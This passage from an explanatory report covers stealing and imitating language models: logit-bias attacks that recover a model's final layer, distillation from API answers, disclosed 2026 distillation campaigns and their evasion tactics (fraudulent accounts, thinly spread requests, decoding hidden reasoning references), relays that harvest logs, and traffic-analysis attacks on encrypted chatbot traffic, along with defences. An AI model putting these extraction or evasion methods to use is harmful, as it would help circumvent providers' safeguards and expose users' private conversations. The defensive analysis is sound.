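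The final matrix is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA model, it would hold 262 million of 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extract the layer before it, and no immediate practical use for what they took. The hidden size may interest a competitor more, because it often correlates with a model's total size.

After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023, when it stopped customers from requesting log-probabilities for the words of their own prompts.

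### What each countermeasure costs and leaves open

Rounding the scores has little effect on customers, since few of them need a fraud score to five decimal places, but it also gives logistic regression little protection. If the spam filter rounds a probability of 0.2 to two decimal places, the attacker's equation is off by at most about 0.03, and extra queries reduce the effect of such errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not hinder equation-solving at all. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using labels alone. Rounding protected some decision trees better, because it gave more of their leaves the same score.

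Rounding a neural network's answers hides the tiny differences that the 2020 attack measures, but an attacker can take larger steps between inputs. The attacker estimates how sharply a score bends by comparing the answers for three inputs spaced s apart and dividing the result by s². If the service rounds to four decimals, rounding can throw off that estimate by up to 2 when the steps are 0.01, but only by about 0.002 when they are 0.3.

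*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports this effect in an attack on a type of layer used in language models, one that has a smooth curve in place of ReLU's sharp switch. With answers rounded to four decimals, the attack's recovery score was 0.33 at the smaller step and 0.92 at the larger one. Random noise of a similar size gave almost the same result. Rounding is worth using because it has almost no downside, but an owner should test it against an attacker who knows the answers are rounded.

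Returning only labels is a stronger measure, but some customers need the scores. A shop that sends borderline payments to a human reviewer, for example, uses the score to identify them. When deep networks return only labels, attacks have been demonstrated only on the small networks that Ito and colleagues studied. An attack on a linear model still works, but it takes thousands of queries instead of dozens. A query limit could make that impractical if the owner can tell customers apart.

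An attacker can work out a language model's logits even if the API hides probabilities, as long as customers can set the logit bias. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model produces it, and the amount required shows how far its logit was below the highest one. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this attack takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API also returns log-probabilities. They estimate that it costs about ten times as much overall, so recovering ada's final matrix would cost perhaps $40 instead of $4. The same attack works if the API offers both logit bias and log-probabilities but doesn't allow both in one request.

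Removing the logit bias stops these attacks, but some customers use it to keep a model's output within a fixed format or to adjust its style. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of text fragments that the model must not produce. This looks like the best compromise among the measures they discuss, because it blocks the attacks and preserves one common use of the feature. They warn that other settings, such as the randomness setting, could also leak logits over many queries.

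The other proposed defenses are less attractive. Adding enough noise to the logits would prevent the attack but could make the model less useful. Capping the number of biased queries per prompt would work only if the provider pooled all its customers' records, because an attacker can open many accounts. Pooling those records would itself be a privacy risk. The provider could also pad the final layer with meaningless extra dimensions, which customers would hardly notice but which would make an attacker overestimate the model's width.

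TraintoDefend trains a ReLU network to resist extraction by making the weights of different neurons similar, so that an attacker has trouble telling which measurements belong to which neuron. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes it as the only defence that researchers still believed effective against this family of attacks, and defeats it by sorting the measurements in a way that accounts for the similarity.

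## Imitating a model by training on its answers

Calculating weights from answers has so far worked only on small networks and on the last layer of large ones. An attacker who wants a large language model's abilities, but not its exact weights, can use distillation instead. The attacker chooses prompts that exercise the skills to copy, records the answers of the target model (the teacher), and trains a second model (the student) to reproduce them. The student is usually a model that anyone can download.

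The choice of prompts matters as well as their number. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

### The training loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the student is from the teacher. This number is the loss. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives the next word a probability of 0.7 for "mat", 0.2 for "floor" and 0.1 for "roof". The student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Write p(v) for the teacher's probability of a word v and q(v) for the student's. If the attacker can see all of the teacher's probabilities, the loss at this point in the text is

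L_full = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

where the sum runs over every possible word. Here it comes to 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.61, or 0.89. The lowest value it can take is 0.80, which the student reaches only by giving the same probabilities as the teacher. Training reduces the total loss over every position in every recorded answer.

An attacker who sees only text knows which word y the teacher chose, but not how likely it was. The loss is then

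L_text = −ln q(y)

If the teacher wrote "mat", this is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The student could reduce it to zero by becoming certain of "mat", so a single recorded answer pushes the student towards overconfidence and carries no information about "floor" and "roof". Many recorded answers to the same prompt fix this, because the teacher would write "mat" about 70% of the time and the average of L_text would converge to L_full. Text alone can therefore teach the student the same probabilities, but it takes more answers. Since commercial APIs return at most a few of the probabilities, imitators of large models mostly use L_text.

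### Reasoning traces and grades

A student learns very little from a bare answer to a hard question. If the teacher answers "What is 17 × 24?" with "408", the student learns to write 408 after that question and may be no better at 18 × 23. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that these add up to 408, then L_text includes terms for each of those steps, and similar steps appear in other problems. Developers call such text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes reasoning as among the most expensive abilities to develop, which makes it tempting to train on another model's traces instead.

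DeepSeek measured the benefit on its own models in its 2025 report on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It first trained an open model with 32 billion parameters by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. That model solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. DeepSeek then trained the same kind of model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of them with reasoning, and it solved 72.6%. DeepSeek owned R1 and could read every reasoning trace in full.

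Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, because many US developers hide it and show customers a summary or just the answer. OpenAI calls the hidden text "protected reasoning", and most of the recent campaigns have tried to obtain it.

Grades are useful for a different reason. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose it writes four answers to one question and the teacher grades them 9, 5, 4 and 2 out of ten. The average is 5, so training raises the probability of the answer that got 9, lowers that of the answers that got 4 and 2, and leaves the other alone. In symbols, training moves the student's weights in the direction of

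Σ (r − r̄) ∇ ln q(y)

where r is the grade of answer y, r̄ is the average grade, and ∇ ln q(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more likely.

Recorded answers contain only what the teacher would write, so they don't show the student how to recover from its own mistakes. Grades can be given to the student's own answers, including those mistakes. They also don't limit the student to the teacher's level, because it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. As CNAS notes, a capable grader adds nothing where a simple check is enough, as in arithmetic, but is valuable where results are hard to judge, as in converting an entire codebase to another programming language. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria for this purpose.

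Imitators can also use the teacher to write new training problems or to remove errors and duplicates from data they already have. An owner who watches only for customers collecting finished answers would miss much of this traffic.

### How close a student gets

In 2023, imitation seemed unpromising. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*). Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More specific tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the recorded answers didn't cover well.

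Students now start from far stronger open models than they did in 2023, and the recordings contain worked solutions to hard problems instead of short chats. The 2023 result was also consistent with gains on tasks that the recordings covered heavily, and today's campaigns concentrate on a few valuable skills such as coding.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows what an attacker can do with text alone. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of models, as students. They trained one set of students in the ordinary way, by minimising L_text. For the other set, they trained another model, called the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student whenever its answers passed for the teacher's. The discriminator improved along with the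 student, so it could keep grading the student's own writing without further help from GPT-5-Chat.

The new method beat the ordinary one at every size. With it, a student with 7 billion parameters did about as well as a 14-billion student trained in the ordinary way, and a 14-billion student scored about the same as GPT-5-Chat on a test of everyday chat prompts.

That result is weaker evidence of successful imitation than it appears, because another language model judged the answers, and general impressions of quality misled the raters in 2023. The student was also a finished chat model before the experiment began, so distillation can account only for its improvement. And the score measures the quality of the answers, not their agreement with the teacher's, so it gives no estimate of fidelity. DeepSeek's mathematics result is better evidence that distillation transfers ability, because a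 competition problem has a right answer. Given both experiments, it is reasonable to expect that a well-chosen campaign can bring a student close to its teacher on the targeted skills, but neither experiment supports the idea that the student matches its teacher on all skills.

### The documented campaigns

Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic, which disclosed campaigns by three Chinese companies in February 2026 and by seven that September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

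| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 | Reasoning traces, tool use, coding |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 | Reasoning traces, grading |
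| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 | Reasoning traces, data cleaning |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 | Training data from coding sessions |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding, tool use |
| SenseTime | – | No count | Transcripts bought from resellers |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. In July, DeepSeek's traffic exceeded its entire February figure about every five hours. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls it the largest campaign it has measured and reports that the recorded reasoning went into training three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

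These figures count exchanges, only some of which became training data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges were customer requests that the companies had quietly passed on to Claude. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant for its research. Adding up exchanges therefore overstates how much the student models learned from, although counting the campaigns that nobody noticed would raise the total.

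Anthropic attributed the February campaigns with what it calls high confidence, using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The attribution is detailed and plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

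Google reported a smaller campaign in February 2026. The campaign sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google did not name the operator.

In the case OpenAI made public on 30 September 2026, the operators spread their requests thinly across many accounts. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which is too few for any sensible per-account limit to stop. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. The operators did obtain protected reasoning. OpenAI blames people working for Moonshot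 for a "core cluster" of the activity, but Johnson points out that it published no technical evidence for this. OpenAI also said it did not know whether all the activity was connected.

### The advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They believe the Chinese government probably knew. Anthropic's September report lists the same companies except StepFun, and also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime.

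The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 is built. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve American models came out after R1. The earliest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, appeared in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, both after the period the agencies give.

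Part of this could have an innocent explanation, because DeepSeek kept the same names for later versions, which could have learned from later teachers. It released a revised R1 in May 2025 and several revisions of V3 over the rest of the year. But the list would then be evidence about the revisions and couldn't show how DeepSeek built the original R1 of January 2025, for which only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative were available.

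The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is certainly a poor guide to what the model cost, since DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research. However, the dates make the advisory a weak source on how much distillation would add.

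### Theft or breach of contract

Google calls the copying of Gemini intellectual property theft, while OpenAI describes the July campaign as a violation of its terms of service. Theft would justify criminal charges and sanctions, but a breach of contract is normally left to the two parties to settle in court.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating how the operators gained access to Claude and what they used it for as a single act. They gained access with false identities, stolen payment cards and other people's credentials. CNAS considers some of this probably criminal under US law, as wire fraud or unauthorised computer access, and it would be so regardless of what they used Claude for.

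Training on the answers is much harder to fit into existing law. Copyright offers little help because in the United States it protects only works with a human author. Trade secret law is hard to apply to an answer that the owner has sold to a customer, though it looks more promising for protected reasoning, which the owner tries to withhold. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it may not reach a company that bought its transcripts from someone else. According to a summary of Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, a Chinese specialist in intellectual property believes that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law has a clear definition of distillation that a court could apply.

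The industry is split. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised acquisition of data. Its signers accepted that unlawful extraction is a problem but wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of sweeping restrictions. Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed at the start, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. In August Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and drew attention to its use of distillation in training.

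Critics also accuse the complaining companies of hypocrisy, because those companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. The Decoder's report on the complaints about data theft includes a pointed "yes, you read that right". The criticism is fair with regard to the companies' consistency, but it doesn't affect whether someone may open an account with a stolen card.

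OpenAI's definition of adversarial distillation applies to anyone, but CNAS restricts the term to developers connected with a foreign adversary. An American start-up that did the same thing to Claude would fall outside CNAS's definition. That scope may be sensible for sanctions, but it is an odd way to define theft. On the public evidence, "theft" describes the stolen cards and credentials well, but "breach of contract" is the safer term for the training itself until a court or legislature decides otherwise.

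### How much of Chinese progress it explains

The volume of copied text is the most concrete evidence that distillation matters. Nathan Lambert, of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the text fragments that models read and write. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. CNAS, which cites both figures, concludes that even one company's share of the exchanges would exceed R1's example answers "by orders of magnitude".

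The arithmetic doesn't support that. A third of Lambert's range is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is one order of magnitude. The shares were also far from equal. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. At Lambert's rate of roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share was between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set. MiniMax's volume is large, and so is DeepSeek's since July, but the February figures don't show that DeepSeek depended on Claude.

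Lambert's rate also changes the earlier estimate that 16 million exchanges could carry only about 3% of a trillion-parameter model's file, which assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange. If exchanges are ten or more times longer, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could in theory carry more data than the whole file. Nobody has a method for calculating such a model's weights from text, but the bit count alone no longer rules out an exact copy in an attack on this scale.

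CNAS also offers several indirect arguments that distillation helps. Well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market keep paying for these campaigns, which they would be unlikely to do if they gained nothing. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has urged Chinese AI companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China also has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so its developers must be getting such data from somewhere else. Together, these arguments make it likely that distillation helps, but they don't measure how much.

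Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that such runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to extract or because they concentrated limited resources on the skills that earn money. Anthropic reports that in its own research distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. It also competes with these companies and supports US export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the answer.

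DeepSeek has denied the most specific charge, that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Its researchers made the denial in exchanges with referees, which *Nature* published with the R1 paper in September 2025. They accepted that R1's base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web, as almost any model trained on web pages now is. The denial concerns the original R1, so it does not cover the accusations about 2026.

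In November 2026, Z.ai missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Z.ai relied partly on answers from American models to keep to its schedule. But this is one person's account, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to it. That same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said it matched models three or four times its size.

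The view that fits the evidence best is that distillation makes a substantial but unmeasured contribution, which was larger in 2026 than in 2024 and differs between companies. The public evidence is not enough to support the advisory's stronger claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but the 190 million exchanges are hard to reconcile with the claim that it hardly matters.

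### The American response

The US government has so far issued more statements than penalties. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible for such theft. The same day, Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the companies' own safeguards had seen mixed success, because every obstacle to misuse also makes the product harder for honest customers to use.

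A day later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused entities based mainly in China of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract American capabilities, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The office promised to help companies defend themselves and to explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. On 5 June a presidential memorandum told agencies to partner with companies against distillation, Caixin Global reports.

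Sanctions have proved harder. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June. In July the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a warning to Washington over the threat of AI sanctions (*US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). By 15 October the government had still not listed any Chinese company over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

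Adding a company to the Entity List might not achieve much. The Commerce Department, which keeps the list, does not count answers from a hosted model as a controlled export, so an American provider might still be free to serve a listed company. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency, which would allow a direct ban on providing AI services to named companies, followed by full financial sanctions if those companies carried on. It also asks for official guidance that AI companies can share warning signs without breaking competition or privacy law. This second proposal is more modest and probably more useful, since a campaign spread over several providers may look unremarkable to each of them.

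The firmest measure so far targets computing power. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule doesn't stop a company from collecting a model's answers, but it can make it harder to train a student model on them. The Business Times' source expects it to delay GLM-5.5 into 2027.

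## Learning from other people's traffic

A business that relays other people's requests to a model gets prompts its customers wrote and answers they paid for, while a company that distils the model through its own accounts has to invent the prompts and pay for the answers itself. How much an observer of this traffic learns depends mainly on whether they can read the text or see only encrypted packets.

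### Who can read the text

Many programs reach a language model through a relay instead of contacting its owner directly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why an ordinary relay can read everything that passes through it. The customer's program opens an encrypted connection to the relay, which decrypts the request, picks one of its own accounts with the model's owner, and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The answer comes back the same way. While the relay's server handles a request, it holds the prompt, the answer and any exchanges with software tools as plain text.

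Aggregators such as OpenRouter openly sell access to many companies' models through one account, under agreements with the owners. Resellers that Chinese developers call "transfer stations" sell access to people the owner refuses to serve. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes them operating publicly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. Applications built on a rented model also see users' requests and the model's replies, as do the logging tools that developers use to find faults. A company with its own model can also forward its customers' requests to a rival's model without telling them.

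The model's owner sees the relay's details instead of the customer's. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users, which helps distillers avoid detection.

Customers can sometimes catch a relay that tampers with their traffic. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 relays, of which 18 misused customers' credentials and nine inserted malicious commands for the customer's software to run. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. Nine relays gave measurably different answers to factual questions on at least one model. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for the same request.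 But a relay can store every conversation and still return correct answers, so these tests can't show whether it keeps records.

### From log to training data

In spring 2026, Qian reported that several Chinese developers considered the logs the real source of profit for transfer stations, and cheap access a way to attract customers. At the time, nobody had verified that operators were systematically selling the logs. Datasets of Claude's reasoning from unclear sources were circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

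Anthropic described two specific cases that September. SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through applications or routing services that logged and sold the conversations. MiniMax ran its own relay through a shell company that didn't disclose the connection. Anthropic concludes that the relay's purpose was to harvest conversations, because it offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's. That is suggestive, but a relay run purely for resale profit might offer the same models.

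Moonshot and DeepSeek used their own customers' requests. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude and showed customers the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek picked out customers using its models through certain coding programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded some of their requests.

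Xiaomi answered its customers' requests with its own model but saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract developers whose sessions it could use this way. Most of the replaying began as the trial was ending.

These companies also exposed their customers' secrets to Anthropic. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person for analysis. A DeepSeek customer's requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

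Coding sessions make especially good training data. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a failing test, the model edits a file, the test passes and the developer moves on. The log now contains a real problem, a solution and evidence that the solution works. Anyone who holds the log can discard the failed sessions, remove duplicates and train a student model on the rest. Xiaomi also had Claude reconstruct the developers' working environments from the transcripts, where a student model can attempt the same task repeatedly.

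The logs don't normally contain Claude's full reasoning. Instead, the API returns an encoded reference to it, which lets Claude continue from its earlier reasoning in the next request. Moonshot and DeepSeek found that they could save these references and get Claude to turn them back into readable reasoning in a new session. A stored log could therefore reveal reasoning that the customer had never been able to read.

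A relay operator who only records traffic can't choose the questions. Logs from people building websites, for example, will be of little use to a developer who wants a student model to improve at competition mathematics. But the requests come from real customers with ordinary purposes, so a model owner who looks for suspicious prompts won't find any.

Buyers of logs also have to trust the seller about which model produced them. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays in which a model sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% through the official API. Someone who trains a model on such logs may be copying a much weaker model than the one they paid for.

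### What one relay could collect

If a relay has 10,000 daily users who each send r requests a day, it records 10,000 × 30 × r = 300,000r exchanges in a 30-day month.

| Requests per user per day | Exchanges per month | Campaign for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 million | Xiaomi: over 400,000 in 20 days |
| 40 | 12 million | DeepSeek: over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| 200 | 60 million | Alibaba: about 50 million a month, on average |

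Ten requests a day would suit someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions, but coding agents send far more because they call the model again after every step. Anthropic describes one relay with more than a dozen customers that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If 15 customers accounted for 20,000 messages over five days, each averaged about 270 messages a day, or roughly 130 exchanges if the count includes both questions and answers. The middle row is therefore a cautious estimate for a relay that serves mostly programmers.

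Much of this material would be repetitive or useless, partly because an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each step. If only one exchange in ten were worth keeping, the relay in the middle row would still gain 1.2 million examples a month. That is more than the roughly 800,000 in DeepSeek's experiment with R1, although most of those included full reasoning. A single medium-sized relay could therefore collect as many examples as a large campaign, though their quality would probably be lower.

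### What encrypted packets reveal

A network operator can't read encrypted text but can still measure the packets that carry it. The usual encryption methods add a fixed number of bytes to each message, so a longer message produces a longer packet. Chatbots usually send each token as soon as the model produces it, so an eavesdropper gets a separate measurement for almost every word.

Suppose a chatbot answers "The biopsy was clear." in five tokens and sends each token in its own packet with 120 bytes of overhead. The packets contain 123, 127, 124, 126 and 121 bytes. Subtracting 120 gives token lengths of 3, 7, 4, 6 and 1, counting the space before a word as part of its token. "The answer was wrong." has the same token lengths, so an eavesdropper needs context to choose between the two sentences.

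In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained language models to reconstruct a chatbot's answers from the lengths of their tokens. One model guessed the first sentence of an answer, and another guessed each later sentence using the one before as context. They also trained the models on typical answers from the target chatbot, which tends to repeat its own phrases. They reconstructed 29% of answers accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. Eleven of the 16 services they examined were vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude.

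Timing can leak information even when packet sizes are hidden. Some services speed up their models by having a quicker method guess several tokens ahead, so predictable text arrives faster. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), Carlini and Nasr used only the delays between packets to tell whether someone had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or 50 random ones. They identified half of the cases with no false alarms.

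In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to detect a single topic instead of reconstructing the text. They asked 28 hosted models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on phrasings not used in training. Each classifier's score combined precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that are flagged). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models and between 71% and 94% for the others.

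A government or internet provider would be looking for a few such conversations among a great many others. McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if one conversation in every 10,000 were a target. For 17 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could find 20% of the targets without flagging any other conversations.

That projection is fragile because the published figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. One false alarm among those would mean about four for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, while the eavesdropper would catch on average only a fifth of a target conversation, so precision would fall from 100% to under 5%. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. The experiment shows convincingly that encrypted traffic reveals topics, but it can't establish that mass surveillance would produce almost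 no false alarms.

### Recognising a model by its traffic

In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) showed that the time between tokens can also help identify the model. They ran 16 small open models on the same graphics card. Within a family, larger models were slower because each token took more computation. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters took 2.9 milliseconds per token on average, while Llama 3 with 8 billion took 7.0. They then trained a classifier on traffic from ten commercial models. They report that it remained accurate when tested on a different day, from another location and through a virtual private network (VPN), which adds another layer of encryption and routing.

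Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 interactions with ten open models of about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy according to their summary, but 95.7% according to their detailed breakdown. With 20 models to choose from, accuracy was 92.2%. They also tried to identify which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as summarising or writing code. Accuracy for this was 76.7% in the summary, but 67.4% in the detailed results on new prompts. Random guessing would give 16.7%.

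The researchers also studied teams of AI agents working together. They could tell which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with about 86% accuracy, or 66.5% to 78% when they used only one agent's traffic.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers ran the models on their own server and captured traffic before the internet could disturb its timing. The classifier had also been trained on traffic from every candidate model, whereas a real eavesdropper may encounter a model they have never recorded. It easily distinguished two models built on the same base and most often confused two from different families, so it was recognising whole systems rather than architectures.

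None of these studies recovers a large model's weights from encrypted traffic. Packet sizes depend on the text, so they can't reveal more about the weights than the text itself would, and no known method can recover the weights from that. Timing adds information, but mainly about the model's speed and the hardware it runs on. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the most informative group of packet measurements carried 3.02 bits about which of the ten models was answering, out of the 3.32 bits (log₂(10)) needed to identify one of ten. By comparison, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example has a file of 8 trillion bits.

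An eavesdropper could still train a student model on answers reconstructed by the method of Weiss and colleagues, but many of those answers would be guesses by the eavesdropper's own model, and genuine answers are easy to buy. Traffic analysis is more useful to a model thief for choosing a target. If it shows that a business is running a model the thief can already download, there may be little left to steal except the changes the business has made to it.

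### Protecting encrypted traffic

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o-mini, which proved unusually hard to protect. They simulated two of the defences by altering recorded traffic.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
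| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Even a drop of four or five points may greatly reduce the attack's precision when targets are rare. In the main experiment, the attack scored 98.6% against GPT-4o-mini hosted by OpenAI and 93.4% against the same model hosted by Microsoft. At one target in 10,000 and a recall of 20%, the projected precision was 100% for the OpenAI-hosted model and 1.5% for the Microsoft-hosted one. These projections have the same weakness as before, but they support McDonald and Bar Or's view that random padding probably makes the present attack impractical.

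Padding is the obvious first step because it adds so little overhead. The web company Cloudflare adopted it after the 2024 study, and OpenAI and Microsoft followed in 2025. Sending tokens in groups isn't reliable on its own. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% against them. For most of the other models tested, though, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk, and at 50 tokens a second it would delay text by no more than a tenth of a second. Fake packets are harder to justify, since they gave about the same protection as padding but added much more overhead.

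None of these defences hides everything. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed either the packet-size or the timing measurements, their classifier still identified the model about 96% of the time, because measurements of how packets group together carried much of the same information. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide far more, but it would waste bandwidth and slow the service.

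### Keeping relays from reading or using the text

Padding does not protect against a relay, because the relay decrypts the text. Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, a system that lets a relay forward requests that its operator cannot read. The part that handles the text runs in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the machine's operator. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the exact program in the enclave. The operator can still choose accounts and charge for usage.

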